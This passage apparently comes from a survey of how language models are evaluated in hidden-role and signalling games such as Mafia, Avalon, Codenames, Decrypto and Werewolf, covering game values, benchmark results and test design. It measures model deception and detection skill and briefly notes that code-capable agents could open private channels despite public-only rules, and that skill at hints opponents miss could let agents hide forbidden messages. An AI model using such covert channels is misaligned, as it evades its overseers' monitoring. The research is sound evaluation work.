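where xᵢ is the strategy of player i's majority self, y is the joint strategy of all the minority selves, and U is the majority's expected payoff. The majority also decides how many rounds of messages the players exchange before each move and how long the messages can be. If the minority members share all their information, a single adversary can stand in for all their minority selves.

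Every player may know the majority's joint strategy before the roles are dealt, including those who turn out to be mafiosi, so the majority has to commit first. If the minority committed first, the majority could choose a long password that does not appear in the minority's strategy and have every villager begin by saying it. Anyone who failed to say it would be a mafioso. Carminati and colleagues proved that, with private messages, the majority gets the same value when the minority commits first as it would if everyone knew the teams from the start.

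A village tuned against one fixed set of mafiosi could benefit from the same trick. It might find a phrase or habit that these mafiosi never copy, and win nearly every game until it meets opponents that do copy it.

### Five players and one secret opponent

The matching game shows how much the available messages matter. This time there are five players, and the dealer secretly makes one of them the opponent. All five choose 0 or 1 at the same time, and the four teammates win only if all five choices match.

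Without messages, the four teammates can each flip a coin. Each matches the opponent's choice with probability 1/2, so the team wins with probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, whatever that choice is. The team cannot guarantee more because, as in the three-player game, the opponent picks the number the teammates are less likely to agree on.

Public discussion does not help the team, and the value is still 1/16. The opponent talks as a teammate would until the discussion ends. Everyone has then heard the same messages, so any randomness left in the teammates' choices is independent, and the opponent can again pick the less likely number.

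With private messages, the teammates could choose a suspect at random and share a coin flip among everyone else. They would name the right suspect one time in five and then win half the time, so their overall chance of winning would be 1/10. A better plan is easiest to describe with a trusted helper who sends each player a private recommendation. The helper picks one of twelve patterns at random: everyone gets 0, everyone gets 1, or one player gets a different number from the other four, which can happen in ten ways.

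Suppose the opponent receives a 0. Six patterns are consistent with this, and they are equally likely:

- In one pattern, everybody has a 0, so the opponent has to choose 1 to stop the team from winning.
- In another, everybody else has a 1, so the opponent has to choose 0.
- In the remaining four, one of the teammates is the odd one out, and the team loses whatever the opponent does.

The opponent can block the team in only one of the first two patterns, so the team wins with probability 1/6. The opponent can keep the team from doing better by following the recommendation with probability 1/6 and doing the reverse with probability 5/6. If everyone has the same recommendation, the team wins only when the opponent follows it, which happens with probability 1/6. If one player has a different recommendation, the team wins only if that player is the opponent and reverses it, which happens with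 probability 1/5 × 5/6 = 1/6. The team always loses under any other pattern.

If everybody knew who the opponent was, the other four could share a coin flip and win half their games. The game's value is therefore 1/16, 1/6 or 1/2, depending on what the players know and how they can communicate.

The order of moves also affects the team's best result. Suppose the players choose one after another, without seeing each other's choices, and can talk publicly in between. Player 1 chooses first. Player 2 then announces a random number, and the remaining teammates all choose it. If player 1 is the opponent, they have already chosen and will match the announced number half the time, so the team wins at least 1/10 of its games. Test software that queries one model at a time and allows discussion between queries could therefore make a game with a value of 1/16 easier for the team.

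### Replacing the trusted helper

Carminati and colleagues call the helper a *mediator* and use it to solve much larger games. They proved that if a mediator is known to be on the majority's side, the majority loses nothing by following a very simple procedure. At each step, every majority member privately tells the mediator what they have observed, the mediator recommends an action to every player, and the majority members follow their recommendations. Minority members may lie to the mediator, but only with reports that a majority member could have made truthfully, because any other report would expose them.

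If a single adversary controls the minority, the result is a two-player zero-sum game between the mediator and the adversary. Standard solvers can handle this game, and it has at most |H|^(k+1) positions, where |H| is the number of positions in the original game and k is the number of minority members. For a fixed k, the solution time grows polynomially with the size of the original game.

Most hidden-role games have no trusted mediator, but the players can simulate one using *secure multi-party computation*. These cryptographic protocols let a group calculate a result from everyone's private inputs while each member learns only their own output. The players also split the mediator's memory into pieces, so that any group of more than half the players can reconstruct it and any group of less than half learns nothing about it. The protocol works if the minority is less than half of the players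 and every pair of players has a private channel in addition to the public one. The majority can make the chance of failure as small as it likes.

Without these conditions the calculation becomes much harder. It is NP-hard if the players have only public messages and coNP-hard if the minority members cannot coordinate perfectly. Both kinds of problem are thought to be intractable. For public messages, Carminati and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can find the value in finite time. This is unfortunate for evaluators, because players in these games usually communicate in public. The value with private messages is still a useful upper limit on the value with only public messages, since the majority could always ignore its private channels.

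Carminati and colleagues expect optimal play to involve messages that look nothing like natural language. A team of chatting language models seems unlikely to run such a protocol unprompted, but agents that can execute code might. Public-key cryptography lets two players create a private channel out of public messages if their opponents have limited computing power, so a rule that all messages must be public may not keep agents with coding tools from talking privately.

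### The cost of hidden roles

Carminati and colleagues measure how much a majority loses by not knowing its own members. Their *price of hidden roles* is the value when everybody knows the teams divided by the value when the roles are hidden. They calculate its worst case for *normalized* games, in which the majority is certain to win if the teams are public. In these games, the price is at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely assignment of players to teams. (The theorem's formal statement prints p, but the proof establishes 1/p.) For n players with k opponents, the worst case is n choose k, the number of ways to pick the opponents.

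The limit follows from a crude strategy in which the majority assumes that the most likely assignment is the true one and plays as it would if the teams were public. The assumption is right with probability p, so the majority keeps at least that fraction of the value it would have with public teams. In some games, no strategy does better. One example is a game in which all the players must simultaneously name the complete teams, and the majority wins only if all its members are right. If there are five players and two of them are opponents, the majority wins one game in ten.

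The six-player Mafia game comes close to this worst case. On its first morning there are five players and two mafiosi, so the limit is 10, and the village's value of 2/15 corresponds to a price of 7.5. The village loses if it makes a single mistake, so it has to name both mafiosi in a row. Its chance would be 2/5 × 1/4 = 1/10 if nobody died in between, but the killing at night leaves one fewer villager to suspect, which raises the second factor to 1/3 and the chance to 2/15.

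### Exact values for Avalon

Avalon lets its majority make more mistakes and still win. Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe the five-player version in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, with three loyal players and two spies who know each other. The game has up to five missions, which need two, three, two, three and three players. For each mission, a leader proposes a group of players, and everyone votes publicly on it. If a majority rejects the group, the next player becomes leader. Members of an approved group secretly choose whether the mission succeeds or fails. Loyal players must choose success, and a single choice of failure makes the mission fail. Everyone learns how many members chose failure, but not who they were. The spies win after three failed missions, and the loyal players win after three successful ones unless the game includes Merlin.

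Merlin is a loyal player who knows who the spies are. If three missions succeed, the spies get one guess at who Merlin is, and they win if they are right. Merlin therefore has to pass on information without being recognized as its source. Other special roles adjust the balance, such as Mordred, a spy whose identity is hidden from Merlin, and Percival, a loyal player who knows which two players are Merlin and a spy called Morgana but not which is which.

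Serrino and colleagues calculate that five-player Avalon has at least 10⁵⁶ distinct situations a player could face. Carminati and colleagues could find an exact solution because most of these situations do not affect the game's value. A mediator can tell the loyal majority which group to propose and approve, so the calculation can leave out the proposals and votes. With five players, it can also leave out the two-player missions, because the spies gain nothing by making them fail. The loyal players then have three attempts to find a group of three that contains no spy.

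The table shows the share of games that the loyal players win in equilibrium. For five players, it also shows how often three missions succeed and how often the spies then identify Merlin.

| Special roles | Value, 5 players | Three missions succeed | Spies then find Merlin | Value, 6 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 0.300 | – | 0.333 |
| Merlin | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.750 |
| Merlin, Mordred | 0.410 | 0.669 | 0.387 | 0.525 |
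| Merlin, two Mordreds | 0.278 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.291 |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival, Morgana | 0.558 | 0.905 | 0.383 | too large to solve |

Paul Christiano worked out the first two values for five players by hand in 2018. Without special roles, only one of the ten possible groups of three contains all the loyal players, so three attempts find it with probability 3/10. With Merlin, each player can privately tell the mediator "I am Merlin, and these are the spies." Both spies may make the same claim and name innocent players, but this produces at most three different groups, and the loyal players have enough attempts to try them all. Merlin's group always succeeds, but it contains all three loyal players, so its success does not reveal which of them is Merlin, and the spies have to guess.

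With two Mordreds, Merlin knows no more than any other loyal player. It would seem that the loyal players should then win 3/10 of the time on missions and survive the guess 2/3 of the time, for a value of 0.2. The true value is 5/18, or about 0.278, because Merlin can still privately tell the mediator who they are. Call Merlin A and the other players B, C, D and E. The mediator now knows one loyal player for certain, so only six groups of three are possible, and it tries ABC, ABD and ABE. The first attempt is right with probability 1/6, and the spies then have a 1/3 chance of guessing Merlin. The second or third is right with probability 1/3. By then the spies have seen that A and B were in every group, so they guess correctly half the time. The total is

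1/6 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/18

Carminati and colleagues show that the spies cannot reduce this benefit by also claiming to be Merlin. The benefit comes entirely from knowing that someone can be trusted, as with the detective's list in Mafia.

### Using the values in a test

Like the values for known teammates, these values are what a team can guarantee against a best-responding opponent, and a team can exceed them against weaker opponents. If a team of language models wins 55 percent of its five-player games with Merlin and Mordred, well above the guaranteed 0.410, the spies probably made mistakes.

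A result below the value is evidence of poor play only if the players had the communication that the value assumes. In the game without special roles, the loyal players need no private communication. They can draw their three groups at random in public, using the same procedure as the Mafia village, and approve only those groups. They should therefore win at least 30 percent of their games against any spies, and a team that wins 20 percent over a long series is playing badly. With Merlin, the calculation assumes private reports to a mediator. If Merlin can only speak in public, the spies will hear any report, so 0.667 may be out of reach and a team that wins 50 percent could be close to the best possible result.

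To find out how good the spies are, an evaluator has to test them against several different majorities of loyal players. Subtracting the value from 1 gives the win rate spies can guarantee only if they know the loyal players' strategy. In the game without special roles, spies who know it can hold the loyal players to a 30 percent win rate, and so win at least 70 percent of games themselves. Spies who have to choose a strategy without this knowledge can't guarantee any wins, since the loyal players might be using a password.

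## Testing whether teammates understand signals that opponents also see

The values calculated for poker and Avalon assume that teammates understand each other's messages, but in games played with ordinary words, teammates often don't. Some pairs misunderstand each other even when nobody else is listening, so an evaluator should first test each pair on a private channel with no opponent.

### A control without an opponent

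*AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025) presents a puzzle built for this purpose. It has two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees which shape belongs in each position of a row, but not the colors. Bob sees the color of each shape, but his list is in random order. They take turns sending messages and correcting their own copies of the puzzle until both copies are right. Two turns are enough if each player tells the other everything they see. With five pieces, the players fail if they haven't solved the puzzle after ten turns.

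GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 solved all 30 five-piece puzzles, with or without feedback on their progress. Without feedback, Claude 3.5 solved 67 percent, the open-weight model OSS-120B 53 percent and GPT-4o 43 percent. GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3.2-11B solved none. The difficulty of the puzzle doesn't explain these failures, because a single GPT-3.5-turbo agent with both lists solved every five-piece puzzle and a single Llama agent solved 80 percent.

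The models in the middle tended to send one fact at a time. GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama mostly ignored their partner's messages. GPT-3.5-turbo left its copy largely unchanged, while Llama changed each position more than four times on average. In one GPT-4o game, Alice gave the correct order of shapes but assumed Bob could see her copy, and Bob replied with an order he had no basis for.

Claude 3.5 solved fewer puzzles when it got more feedback. It solved 83 percent when both agents knew whose copy was finished, but only 37 percent when they also learned which positions were wrong in each copy. Neither agent could see the other's copy, so a list of the partner's mistakes was probably just confusing. An evaluator should give every model the same feedback.

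This test is now easy for strong models, which makes it a good way to screen pairs before they play against an opponent. An evaluator will learn little from such a game if the pair has failed the test. Passing shows that a pair can share facts when there is no reason to hide any.

### Codenames

In Codenames, a board game from 2015, a misunderstood clue can lose the game. Two teams, red and blue, each have a codemaster and a guesser. There are 25 words on the table: nine red, eight blue, seven that belong to nobody and one assassin. Only the codemasters know which is which. On each turn, a codemaster gives a one-word clue and a number, such as "Hogwarts, 3". The guesser then picks words one at a time, up to one more than the number. Picking a word that isn't the team's own ends the turn, and picking the assassin loses the game. Otherwise, the first team to have all its words uncovered wins.

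A clue should connect as many of the team's words as possible without suggesting any of the others. In one game, OpenAI's o1-preview played both roles, giving the clue "Hogwarts" and then correctly guessing "school", "spell" and "lion". GPT-4o's clue "Picnic, 2" led the guesser to pick "plate" correctly and then "jam" incorrectly.

In Codenames, the other team hears every clue but gains little from it. The opposing codemaster already has the map, and the opposing guesser learns at most which words to avoid. The game therefore mainly tests whether a clue is clear to a teammate.

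Both examples come from *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval, 2024). Its software rejects any clue that contains a word on the board or is part of one. This rule once excluded "education" because "cat" was on the board. The live competition described in *MINDGAMES* (2026) also forbids clues that contain board words.

Most of their tests used a one-team version, where the score is the number of turns needed to find all nine words. Lower scores are better, and a loss counts as 25 turns. They compared language models with older agents that use word vectors, such as GloVe and Word2Vec. A word vector is a list of numbers computed from how words occur together in a large body of text. Two words are "close" if their vectors point in similar directions.

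Two GloVe agents needed 5.2 turns on average and two Word2Vec agents 6.8, and neither pair ever lost. When one agent used GloVe and the other Word2Vec, the average rose to about 12.3 turns and the pair lost almost a quarter of its games. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 averaged 10.5 turns with copies of themselves and 10.9 with each other. Pairing different language models therefore added only about 0.4 turns, far less than mixing GloVe with Word2Vec did, but even with copies of themselves the language models needed more turns than either matched pair of vector agents. The best language model, o1-preview, averaged 8.4 turns with itself. A later revision added o3-mini, at 9.7, and DeepSeek-R1, at 11.2.

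These averages depend heavily on the 25-turn penalty. When DeepSeek-R1 won, it took 6.7 turns, compared with 8.9 for Llama 3.1. But it lost 25 percent of its games and Llama lost 8 percent, so Llama has the better average. Caution was less useful against a second team racing to finish. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave more ambitious clues than the other three models, had the worst self-play average of the four in the one-team game. But in the two-team game, it won about 55 percent of its matches against the other three, second only to GPT-4o.

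More recent work also uses Codenames for training. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) trains a model on a version without the neutral words or the assassin. This is meant to give a cleaner signal of word association, but it also means the model gets no practice at avoiding the assassin.

### Partners with different associations

A vector agent plays well with a copy of itself because both use the same word similarities. Word2Vec once produced the clue "deer" for "buck", "bear" and "robin". A Word2Vec guesser can find all three words from this clue, but a person would probably stop after "buck".

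Partners can also agree about words and still use clues differently. One guesser might always pick as many words as the clue's number, while another stops when none of the remaining words seems close. Bills, Blaylock and Archibald (2024), in *Improving Cooperation in Language Games with Bayesian Inference and the Cognitive Hierarchy*, built agents that try to work out both during play. Each agent starts with a list of possible partner types, which differ in their word vectors or their strategy, and updates its beliefs after every action it sees:

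P(type | action) ∝ P(action | type) · P(type)

Suppose a codemaster initially considers its partner equally likely to be either of two types of guesser. After one clue, the partner picks "bear", which the first type would do 60 percent of the time and the second 10 percent. The probability of the first type rises from 50 percent to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86 percent. The codemaster then chooses the clue that should work best given the updated probabilities.

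Real partners rarely match any type on the list exactly, so Bills and colleagues add random noise to the vectors. This keeps a single surprising guess from permanently ruling out a type. Their agents did better than fixed agents when the partner's associations were uncertain. The method needs some actions to learn from, but a game of Codenames may last only six or seven turns.

An evaluator can separate two abilities. An agent's score in the first few turns with a new partner shows how widely understandable its clues are. Improvement over repeated games with the same partner suggests that the agent is adapting to that partner.

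### One round of Decrypto

In Decrypto, Alice gives hints about a three-digit code. The hints must be clear to Bob, who knows the four keywords, but not to Eve, who hears the same hints without knowing the keywords. Hints must refer to a keyword's meaning, not its spelling or sound, and no code occurs twice in a game.

In an invented game, the keywords are 1 honey, 2 engine, 3 winter and 4 crown. After two turns, everyone knows that "bee" and "hive" stood for 1, "piston" for 2, "snow" for 3, and "king" and "throne" for 4. The new code is 1-4-3. Alice considers three sets of hints. The chances in the table are made up for illustration.

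| Hints | Bob is right | Eve is right | Only Bob is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| nectar, royal, ice | 98% | 90% | 10% |
| land, tree, tale | 20% | 5% | 19% |
| darling, dentist, Vivaldi | 85% | 15% | 72% |

Bob recognizes the first set immediately, but so does Eve. She doesn't need the keywords because she only has to match "nectar" with "bee" and "hive", "royal" with "king" and "throne", and "ice" with "snow".

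The second set is obscure. Alice is thinking of the land of milk and honey, the crown of a tree and *The Winter's Tale*. Bob could just as well connect "tree" with honey or winter. Eve can only guess among the 22 codes that have not yet occurred, but the team gains little from this because Bob is nearly as unsure.

The third set uses what Bob knows and Eve doesn't. Someone who can see the word "crown" can connect "dentist" to it, but someone who has seen only "king" and "throne" probably can't. "Darling" works the same way for "honey", as does "Vivaldi" for "winter", because Vivaldi wrote a concerto called "Winter".

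Lupu and colleagues express the trade-off as a utility for Alice:

U = β log P_L + ε log(1 − P_E)

P_L is the probability that a listener who knows the keywords and takes the hints literally finds the code, and P_E is the probability that Eve finds it. The weights β and ε, each between 0 and 1, represent how much a miscommunication and an interception, respectively, would hurt on this turn. If both weights are 1, Bob's chance is used for P_L, and Bob and Eve guess independently, then U is the logarithm of the table's last column.

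The best hints can change with the score. On the eighth and last turn, a team with no interceptions can be intercepted once without losing, so ε is 0 and "nectar, royal, ice" is the best choice. If the team has one interception and no miscommunications, β is 0 and "land, tree, tale" is best. An evaluator who ignores the score would mark both choices as mistakes.

Bob can also use the trade-off. If a hint fits two keywords and one of them would be obvious to Eve, Alice more likely meant the other. To reason this way, Bob has to think about what Alice thinks Eve knows.

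The formula treats each turn separately, so it leaves out how a clever hint can help Eve in later turns. After the turn, "dentist" joins "king" and "throne" in the public list of hints for digit 4. Few words fit all three, so Eve may now work out that the keyword is "crown".

### What Decrypto has shown

Lupu and colleagues' vector agents are a simple example of the conflict between clarity and secrecy. Alice picks each hint at random from the K nouns closest to the keyword, leaving out any that are closer to another keyword, so a Bob with the same vectors never misreads her. If K is small, the hints are near-synonyms and Eve works out what they mean. A larger K makes this much harder for Eve but not for Bob, because the vectors he shares with Alice are effectively a secret codebook. But when a GloVe agent is paired with a Word2Vec agent, they lose most of their games to miscommunication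 once K is above 128. In GloVe, the 50th closest hint word to "fire" is "oil", which isn't among the closest thousand in Word2Vec.

The main experiments used K = 16 and compared the two vector agents with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, GPT-4o, and a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1. Each match-up had 32 games, repeated three times. The vector agents played better with each other than any pair of language models did, but they miscommunicated far more when paired with a language model. Among the language models, miscommunications depended mainly on which model played Bob, and two copies of the same model did no better than two different models. Lupu and colleagues also tried 625 combinations of prompts with the two Llama models and found that model size mattered more than prompt wording.

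To compare the models with people, the researchers recorded ten games in which two people played against Llama 3.1-70B as Eve. The people won four. The researchers then replayed the games with the same hints and guesses by Eve, but with a different Bob. The per-turn rates below are calculated from the paper's totals, and the model results are averages of three runs.

| Bob | Turns per game | Miscommunications per turn | Interceptions in ten games | Games won |
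|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6.9 | 0.16 | 12 | 40% |
| Claude 3.7, extended thinking | 6.6 | 0.19 | 11 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.5 | 0.34 | 7.3 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 5.2 | 0.33 | 8.7 | 3% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 4.7 | 0.40 | 7.7 | 3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 3.0 | 0.67 | 4.3 | 0% |
| Word2Vec | 2.7 | 0.74 | 3 | 0% |

Most models were clearly worse than the human partners at understanding the human hints. Claude 3.7 came close, and ten games are too few to say much about the remaining difference. The comparison also favors people, since Alice chose her hints for a human partner and could not adjust them when a model misunderstood. Nobody tested how well people understand hints from a model.

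The replays with a different Eve show how noisy results from ten games can be. Llama 3.1-70B intercepted 12 codes in the original games, but only about 8 when it was given the same human hints again. DeepSeek-R1 intercepted 15 and Claude 3.7 intercepted 14, which left the human teams with two wins in ten.

Lupu and colleagues also tested *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what others know and believe. They asked Eve to name the keywords. If she was wrong, they revealed the keywords and asked, in separate prompts, what she had thought before the reveal and what a second interceptor would think. Most models passed a lenient test, which only required an answer different from the real keywords. None scored above 10 percent on the strict test, which required Eve's original answer. Those follow-up prompts did not show her original answer, so a model might fail just because it guesses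 differently each time.

A test of Alice is more relevant to the quality of hints. After choosing her hints, Alice had to predict Eve's guess. Eve was right on about 52 percent of turns, but every model except Llama 3.1-70B predicted that she would be right on nearly all. They predicted this even for the first turn, when Eve has no information and a 1 in 24 chance of guessing the code. Reminding Alice that Eve did not know the keywords made no difference. Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 and o1 were therefore worse than the older Llama at judging whether Eve would be right, although Llama was less accurate at predicting her exact guess. If Alice expected Eve to find the code, she should have chosen different hints.

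These models date from early 2025 or before, and the newest Decrypto results are for a small model. In *ToM2Vec*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict a numerical summary of its partner's reasoning before it acts. As Bob, with an untrained copy as Alice, it won 14.8 percent of 1,000 games, up from 10.4 percent before training. As Eve, it improved from 87.4 to 93.5 percent. The gain as Bob is about three standard errors, so it is probably real. A version trained to describe the partner's reasoning in words scored 13.6 percent as Bob and 93.0 percent as Eve, too close to show that the numerical summary is better. The training did not change Alice's hints, which may be why the team still lost most of its games.

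### Are newer models still too literal?

In *Beneath the Surface*, Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026) tested somewhat newer models in two related games. In the first, a storyteller gives a clue to a picture and scores only if some of the other players, but not all, identify it. GPT-5's clues were obvious to everyone 75 percent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 59 percent of the time. For both models, about 3 percent of clues or fewer were understood by nobody. GPT-5's clue for a picture of a many-headed dragon was "Too many heads of department".

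The models did better when they had something private to refer to. Ahuja and colleagues gave two copies of a model the same set of stories and told them that they shared it. The strongest models then gave 30 to 50 percent fewer obvious clues. GPT-5 referred to the stories in 93 percent of its clues when it was told that its partner had them, but in only 20 percent when it had to infer this from play. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept referring to the stories, but its reasoning seldom showed awareness that another player knew them.

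In the second game, two pairs compete. One player hints at a point on a scale such as "ephemeral to permanent", and both the player's partner and the opponents guess where it is. For every model, the partner guessed closer than the opponents in only about a third of the rounds. GPT-5-mini still won 66 percent of its games, so its win rate is a poor measure of its ability to give hints that its partner understands better than its opponents do. Agents could use that ability to hide forbidden messages, and Ahuja and colleagues advise against training models for it.

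Ahuja and colleagues had no human players for comparison. *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) compares 350 clues from people with 4,200 from models in a similar picture game, and finds that people use cultural references while models describe the picture. Language models rated the clues, and their exact agreement with a human panel ranged from 55 to 80 percent, depending on which quality they were rating. If the finding holds, it would help explain why models' hints are easy to intercept, since a description helps every listener equally.

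### A procedure for testing hints

The evaluator should first check that each model can solve a puzzle like AsymPuzl alone with all the facts, and then with a partner. Models that pass both checks can go on to Decrypto.

Each model should then play Alice, with a copy of itself, every other model and several people taking turns as Bob. People should also give hints to the models. All pairs should get the same keywords and codes, and Eve should be the same model with the same prompt and settings throughout. Keeping Eve fixed also saves money, because ten models make 100 ordered pairs of Alice and Bob but 1,000 combinations if Eve varies too. A smaller repeat with a second Eve can show whether the ranking depends on which model plays Eve.

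Games should continue for all eight turns even after a team has lost. In the human replays, interceptions fell from 12 to 3 when Word2Vec replaced the human Bob, although the hints and Eve's guesses were identical. The games ended sooner, so Eve had fewer chances to guess correctly. Counting interceptions per turn only partly solves this, since later turns are easier to intercept. If every game runs to the end, the evaluator can compare the same turn across pairs.

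For each turn, the evaluator should report separately how often Bob was wrong and how often Eve was right. If Alice's hints work with her copy but not with other partners, she is probably relying on associations that only the copy shares. If everyone understands them, including Eve, they are too obvious. A low interception rate is a good result only if Bob understood the hints, because Alice could prevent Eve from understanding them by choosing words at random.

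## Testing an uninformed majority against an informed minority

In Decrypto, Alice at least knows that Bob is on her side. The villagers in Werewolf have no such certainty about anyone.

During the day, the werewolves need to get the village to execute a villager without looking like a pair. Two players who always vote alike and defend each other soon attract suspicion, so a werewolf may do better by voting against its partner. The villagers see who accused whom, who changed their vote and who died in the night. Each fact is weak evidence, and the villagers have to combine them in a discussion where some speakers are lying. A seer has strong evidence but has to convince the others without proof.

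The werewolves may win because they deceived the villagers well, because the villagers reasoned badly, or because the rules strongly favored the werewolves.

### How the main tests are set up

Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, test models on Mini-Mafia, a version of Mafia with one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. At night, the software always has the mafioso kill a villager and the detective investigate the mafioso. The three survivors exchange short public messages, and then each votes on whom to arrest without seeing the others' votes. The detective and the mafioso normally vote for each other, so the remaining villager decides the game. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek V3.1, GPT-5 Mini, Grok 3 Mini and Mistral 7B, played 14,000 games. The mafioso has no partner, so the game cannot test how a minority coordinates.

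Foaster's Werewolf benchmark has two werewolves, who chat privately at night. One villager is a seer and another is a witch, who can save one victim and poison one player during the game. Before the first night, the players elect a mayor, who breaks ties in the daytime vote. The election gives them something to discuss on the first day, when there is otherwise little behavior to judge. In each match, one model plays both werewolves and another plays the whole village. In the first round-robin, each pair of the seven models played ten matches, for a total of 210. Each model gets separate Elo ratings as werewolf and as villager, and a win raises the rating more when the opponent is strong. GPT-5 came first overall and GPT-OSS last.

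*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) ran 100 games with a seer and a doctor, who can protect one player each night. Before every turn, the players bid from 0 to 10 for the right to speak. The paper does not name the models that played.

*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) builds on the WOLF software but removes the seer and adds a Jester, who wins alone if the village votes to exile them. The Jester tries to look like a werewolf, so a player who acts suspiciously could be either one. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B each played 20 games, with the same model in every role. The Jester won 33 of the 60 games, the villagers 22 and the werewolves 5.

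| Test | Players | Informed minority | Special roles | Minority at night | Debate each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Mafia, Costa and Vicente | 4 | 1 | detective | no choices | 2 rounds |
| Foaster | 6 | 2 | seer, witch, mayor | private chat | 3 rounds |
| WOLF, Agarwal and colleagues | 8 | 2 | seer, doctor | joint choice of victim | about 6 turns |
| Triadic Werewolf, Mittal | 10 | 2 | doctor, Jester | joint choice of victim | up to 12 turns |

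Google DeepMind and the competition platform Kaggle also run a public Werewolf leaderboard as part of their Game Arena. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced it in February 2026. As of 22 January, the top two models were Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, both made by Google DeepMind. The leaderboard in the announcement gives one rating per model and the average cost of a game, so it does not show whether a model ranked where it did because of how it played as a werewolf or as a villager.

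### What the win rates show

Werewolves won 70 percent of games in WOLF and 8 percent in Triadic Werewolf. An evaluator should first compare such figures with how often the minority would win if the village eliminated players at random. Migdał's formula gives this rate for Werewolf without special roles, assuming the game starts at night. In Mini-Mafia the rate is 50 percent, because the villager chooses between two players.

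| Test | Minority won | With random elimination |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-Mafia | 35% | 50% |
| WOLF | 70%, with 20% undecided | 77% |
| Triadic Werewolf | 8% | – |
| Triadic Werewolf with the Jester replaced by a villager, GPT-4.1 only | 0 of 11 games | 70% |

The werewolves' 70 percent win rate in WOLF is no evidence that they deceived well, since they would have won 77 percent of games against villagers who eliminated players at random. The villagers won only 10 percent, compared with 23 percent under random elimination, although they had a seer and a doctor to help them. Both sides could do worse than under random elimination because a fifth of the games ended without a winner. Leaving those games out would raise the werewolves' win rate to 88 percent.

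The WOLF villagers would probably have done better if they had ignored the discussion and exiled players at random. The voting rule may be part of the reason, since WOLF requires a majority to exile a player and a divided village exiles nobody while the werewolves keep killing. Any shortfall the rule doesn't explain must come from villagers voting for the wrong players more often than chance, but the result doesn't show whether the werewolves were persuasive or the villagers gullible.

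One set of games with unnamed models can't test Agarwal and colleagues' starting hypothesis that deception improves faster than detection as models develop. In Mittal's control games without a Jester, which were similar, the GPT-4.1 villagers won every time even though the odds were against them. These results come from different models, rosters and prompts, so they don't show that either outcome is typical.

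The werewolves' poor record with the Jester present is not evidence of bad lying either. In 13 of the 20 GPT-4.1 games, they helped exile the Jester on the first day, which loses the game for everyone else, even though their prompt had warned them about this. They probably could not tell who the Jester was. When Mittal had another model read transcripts and guess the roles, it identified the Jester only 25 percent of the time, chance level for four roles.

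Bauer (2025), in *Deception, Persuasion, and Trust*, found that language models played both sides of Secret Hitler poorly. In this game, players elect governments that enact policies in secret, and a liberal majority faces a group of fascists who coordinate in secret. Models playing fascists failed to keep up their deception and on average harmed their own side's position. The models' games were about 40 percent shorter than games between people. Llama 3.1 70B voted as expert human players did 59.7 percent of the time, compared with 86.7 percent for simple rule-based programs. Each vote is yes or no, so random votes would match the experts' half the time on average. A win rate alone could hide this poor play, because two weak sides can win equally often.

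### Deceiving, detecting and disclosing

Costa and Vicente designed Mini-Mafia to measure three skills separately. The mafioso has to deceive, the villager has to detect the deception, and the detective has to disclose what they know and be believed. If p is the mafioso's chance of winning, their model is

logit(p) = v × (m − d)

where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)), m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. Suppose the detective is better than the mafioso by one unit. A villager with v = 1 lets the mafioso win 27 percent of the time, and a villager with v = 2 only 12 percent. If v = 0, the villager ignores both speakers and the mafioso wins half the games.

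This is the simplest formula in which only the difference between m and d matters and the villager votes at random when that difference or v is zero. With ten models there are 1,000 ways to fill the three roles, and the formula predicts the results for all of them from 30 numbers. Costa and Vicente ran 140 of these combinations, 100 games each. When they fitted the formula to four fifths of them and predicted the rest, its squared error was 77 percent lower than that of a constant guess. The paper gives this constant as 50 percent, but its counts suggest it was the overall average win rate, which is harder to beat. The formula's predictions were least accurate when they gave the mafioso a high chance of winning. In every combination they ran, one model played at least two of the roles, so they have not tested the formula on three different models.

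The table gives the win rates of six of the models in each role, calculated from the paper's counts. Each rate covers 500 games, 100 with each of five models playing the other two roles.

| Model | As mafioso | As villager | As detective |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40% | 71% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 72% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 54% | 71% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 35% | 84% | 73% |
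| GPT-5 Mini | 28% | 58% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 56% | 23% |

A model can be good at one of these skills and poor at another. GPT-5 Mini was the best detective of the ten models but did little better than a coin flip as the villager. Claude Sonnet 4 was average or better as the mafioso and the detective but was the worst villager of the ten.

One game suggests that Claude Sonnet 4 may sometimes have suspected the right player but voted for the wrong one. The detective named the mafioso in the first round. Claude Sonnet 4, playing the villager, said at the end of the discussion that it leaned toward believing the detective, but then voted to arrest the detective. An evaluator could distinguish a misjudgment from a mistaken vote by asking the villager privately, just before the vote, whom it suspects.

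The best detectives spoke up at once. GPT-5 Mini revealed what it knew in the first round in 99.8 percent of its games, while Llama 3.1 8B never revealed it in 69.9 percent of its games. Waiting can hurt even a detective who does speak. In one longer game, a DeepSeek detective made its accusation only after the others had challenged it, and the villager voted against it, reasoning that a real detective would have spoken sooner.

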